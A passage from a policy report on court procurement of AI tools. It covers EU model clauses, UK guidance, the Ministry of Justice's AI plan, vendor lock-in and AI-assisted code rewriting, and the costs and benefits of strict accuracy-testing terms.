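The EU clauses are the most complete set of terms available to a European court, but they leave the buyer to set the required accuracy, which is the hardest part. Suppliers must test against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" fixed in advance, and the buyer fills in the required accuracy in an annex, where the court's table of limits would go. The Commission describes the clauses as a working document and not its official position. Its staff also published a lighter version for AI that is not high-risk and a commentary on how to use both. In *No meaningful progress on EU model clauses for AI procurement*, Sanchez-Graells argues that the commentary does little to explain how to put the clauses into practice or combine them with the rest of a contract. The criticism is fair, because a buyer with no data scientists needs more help with the annex than with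 the clauses.

British guidance gives buyers less to copy. *AI Buyers Guidance*, from the Crown Commercial Service, which arranges purchasing for the public sector, refers readers to other documents on security testing and ending a contract. One is *The Digital, Data and Technology Playbook*, which central departments must follow or explain why they have not. It encourages them to move away from buying through big projects and comes with guidance on contracts for agile development. Another is a policy note with optional questions for finding out whether a bid involves AI.

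Mondaq's *Procuring Trust*, a law firm's article, advises buyers to agree how they will test accuracy in their own use case and to keep checking after go-live. This advice is sound, but each buyer still has to choose the numbers and write the terms. The same gap exists in defence, where, according to CSIS, the Ministry of Defence requires continuing assurance whenever a supplier modifies a model but has not yet turned that rule into concrete contract terms.

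### The Ministry of Justice's plan

The Ministry of Justice's AI plan is a good test of whether anyone has applied the lessons of the Common Platform and the hidden documents. HMCTS circulated the internal findings on the hidden documents in November 2024, eight months before the plan came out.

Some of the plan reflects experience. The ministry promises a "test-and-learn" approach with short pilots and measurable results, and says it will extend contracts only when a tool proves its value. It also wants multi-year funding, because AI needs monitoring and improvement after purchase. The Common Platform went national after one interim evaluation, so linking expansion to evidence is an improvement.

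The ministry lists accuracy, user satisfaction, cost-benefit and time savings as possible measures but sets no pass mark for any of them. The results it reports are mostly about time and satisfaction. For example, probation officers spent half as long on notes with a transcription tool and rated it 4.5 out of 5, but the plan gives no error rate for the notes. An officer might well give a high rating to a tool that leaves out something a person on probation said.

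The section on buying AI has no terms for data rights, model changes or leaving a supplier. A minister told Parliament that the ministry was working with existing suppliers to use their AI and buying through central frameworks (Parallel Parliament, *Administration of Justice*). Both routes are quick, but FEMA's experience with a similar catalogue suggests they leave less room for a buyer's own terms. A Law Gazette columnist also warned about the justice system's reliance on mainly American infrastructure, which they thought had become less dependable.

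The principle "build or buy once, use many times" saves money and avoids duplicated effort, but a fault in a shared system can spread to many kinds of court, as happened with the hidden documents. A shared summarising tool would need a test set for each type of court, because good results on divorce files are weak evidence that the tool will work on asylum files.

The ministry oversees its own use of AI through a steering group of its senior leaders, including some from HMCTS, which sets standards and manages the register of AI risks. The ministry will publish some uses of AI in a government register, and HMCTS has its own framework for responsible AI. Neither provides an outside check on a decision like the one in 2024 to stop looking for hidden documents.

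The Ministry of Justice may have written better terms into individual contracts than appear in the strategy document. It will need them soon, because under its online roadmap AI is due to enter case handling in 2026 and spread across the whole system in 2027. Computer Weekly reports that the government has promised its AI unit more than £12 million in extra funding for the next financial year.

### Cheap rewriting and the cost of leaving

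Much of the advice on lock-in assumes that replacing software is slow and expensive, a weaker assumption than it was a year ago. Sumner (2026), in *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, describes moving Bun, a widely used tool for running JavaScript programs, from one programming language to another. About 64 AI agents at a time, some writing code and others looking for faults in it, moved its 535,496 lines of code in 11 days. The AI would have cost about $165,000 at list prices. Sumner thinks three engineers who knew the code would have needed a year.

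Earlier projects were far slower. The Pragmatic Engineer's *We need to talk about migrations with AI* estimates that the software company Sentry spent $2 million to $4 million over a year and a half converting 95,000 lines of code in 2021. Companies seldom attempted such migrations because they seemed too long and distracting to be practical.

Sumner works at Anthropic and had early access to the Anthropic model that did the rewriting. The new version has held up in use, though. Anthropic's own coding tool has run on it since June, and Sumner lists 19 faults that the rewrite introduced, all since repaired.

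Bun's team owned the software it rewrote, whereas a court with a packaged product usually has no right to the source code while the supplier still supports it. Bun also had a test suite that made more than a million checks and did not depend on the programming language. Sumner merged the new version only when every test passed on every type of computer. Few courts have comparable tests, and even California's year of testing did not reveal the weakness that slowed its civil system once it was in use.

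In one of Bun's 19 faults, the line of code that updated a record sat inside a check that the new language removes from released software, so the update worked during development but never ran after release. In a court system, the same fault could leave a cancelled warrant active, and someone could be jailed by mistake.

Even a perfect rewrite would leave most of the work of switching. The court would still have to convert its data, and North Carolina's experience with a warrant from 2001 shows what can go wrong. Police and prison systems would need new interfaces, on their own timetables. Staff would need retraining, as Oregon's did. North Carolina's dates give a rough idea of the proportions:

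| Stage | Actual time | If AI cut preparation to six months |
|---|---|---|
| Tender to contract | 10 months | 10 months |
| Contract to first courts | 44 months | 6 months |
| First courts to last | 34 months | 34 months |
| Total | 7 years 4 months | 4 years 2 months |

This is a generous estimate of the time AI could save, because Odyssey already existed and much of the 44 months was spent adapting and testing it. Still, taking three years off the total would help a court negotiate, because a court that could credibly leave within a ten-year contract would get a better price even if it stayed.

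When software is cheap to rewrite, a court should also put more weight on getting complete tests and clean data, because AI agents can use them to build a replacement and show that it works. AI reviewers could make independent verification cheaper. California had one part-time checker, whereas Bun had at least two AI reviewers for every change. But Bun's reviewers were copies of the model that wrote the code and may have missed the same mistakes, so a court would still want a person or a different model to check the riskiest parts.

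Leaving the summarising tool should be much easier than leaving a case management system, if the court rehearses it. Once a year, the court could export its data, prompts and logs and run the test files through a competing tool. It could also work without any tool for a week. If the tool normally saves 20 minutes a file, handling that week's 385 or so files would take about 128 extra staff hours. The court would learn whether staff can still do the job unaided, and lawyers could use some of the files to refresh the test set. A tool built into the case management system would be harder to replace, which is a good reason to buy it separately.

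### Whether strict terms keep useful tools out

Suppliers can reasonably object that terms like these will drive them away and delay tools that people need. Courts have backlogs, and small companies already struggle with public contracts. According to Sanchez-Graells's *The UK's AI Opportunities Action Plan*, the British government wants fast, "light-touch" buying for AI pilots. Strict tests also reject some good tools. A tool that omits a key document in one file in 200 is well within the 1 per cent limit but would fail the 1,000-file test 56 per cent of the time. Doubling the test to 2,000 files would cut that to about 21 per cent but add 500 hours of preparation.

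On the assumptions above, this court would spend about 1,900 hours over five years writing the lists, testing five versions, refreshing the files and checking a monthly sample. A tool that saves 20 minutes a file would save about 33,000 hours, so testing would use only about 6 per cent of the time saved. If the tool saved only two minutes a file, testing would use more than half, and the court should probably not buy it.

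Delay is the more serious part of the objection. In the 13 weeks one person spent writing the lists, a working tool could have saved about 1,700 hours, more than three times the hours the lists take. But the court can write the lists before it issues the tender, because the key documents in a closed file do not depend on which product it buys. Several people could then mark a bidder's results within a week.

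Testing burdens small courts most. A court with 1,000 files a year would save about 1,700 hours over five years but spend more than that on testing. Small courts would have to share a test set or rely on a state body to run the tests, as small counties in Texas rely on the state's agreement with Tyler.

The terms require suppliers to provide access, notice and logs but not trade secrets, so a supplier with a good product gives up little. Some will refuse anyway, because one court is a small customer. Johnson and colleagues describe a city whose policy required an AI review before any purchase. When a supplier called basic information about its model's performance "proprietary", the IT director turned the product down. In other cities the reviewers had no power to reject a purchase, and many purchases went ahead although the supplier had not met the city's standards.

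A pilot can start on lighter terms while judges still read every file in full, because they will catch most omissions. Comparing the summaries with the judges' own notes also gives the court its first test data. The full terms should apply before judges start using the summaries to decide what to read. None of the research compares the results of strict and loose AI contracts, so the case for strict terms rests on what went wrong in the court programmes and on the calculation for 20,000 files.
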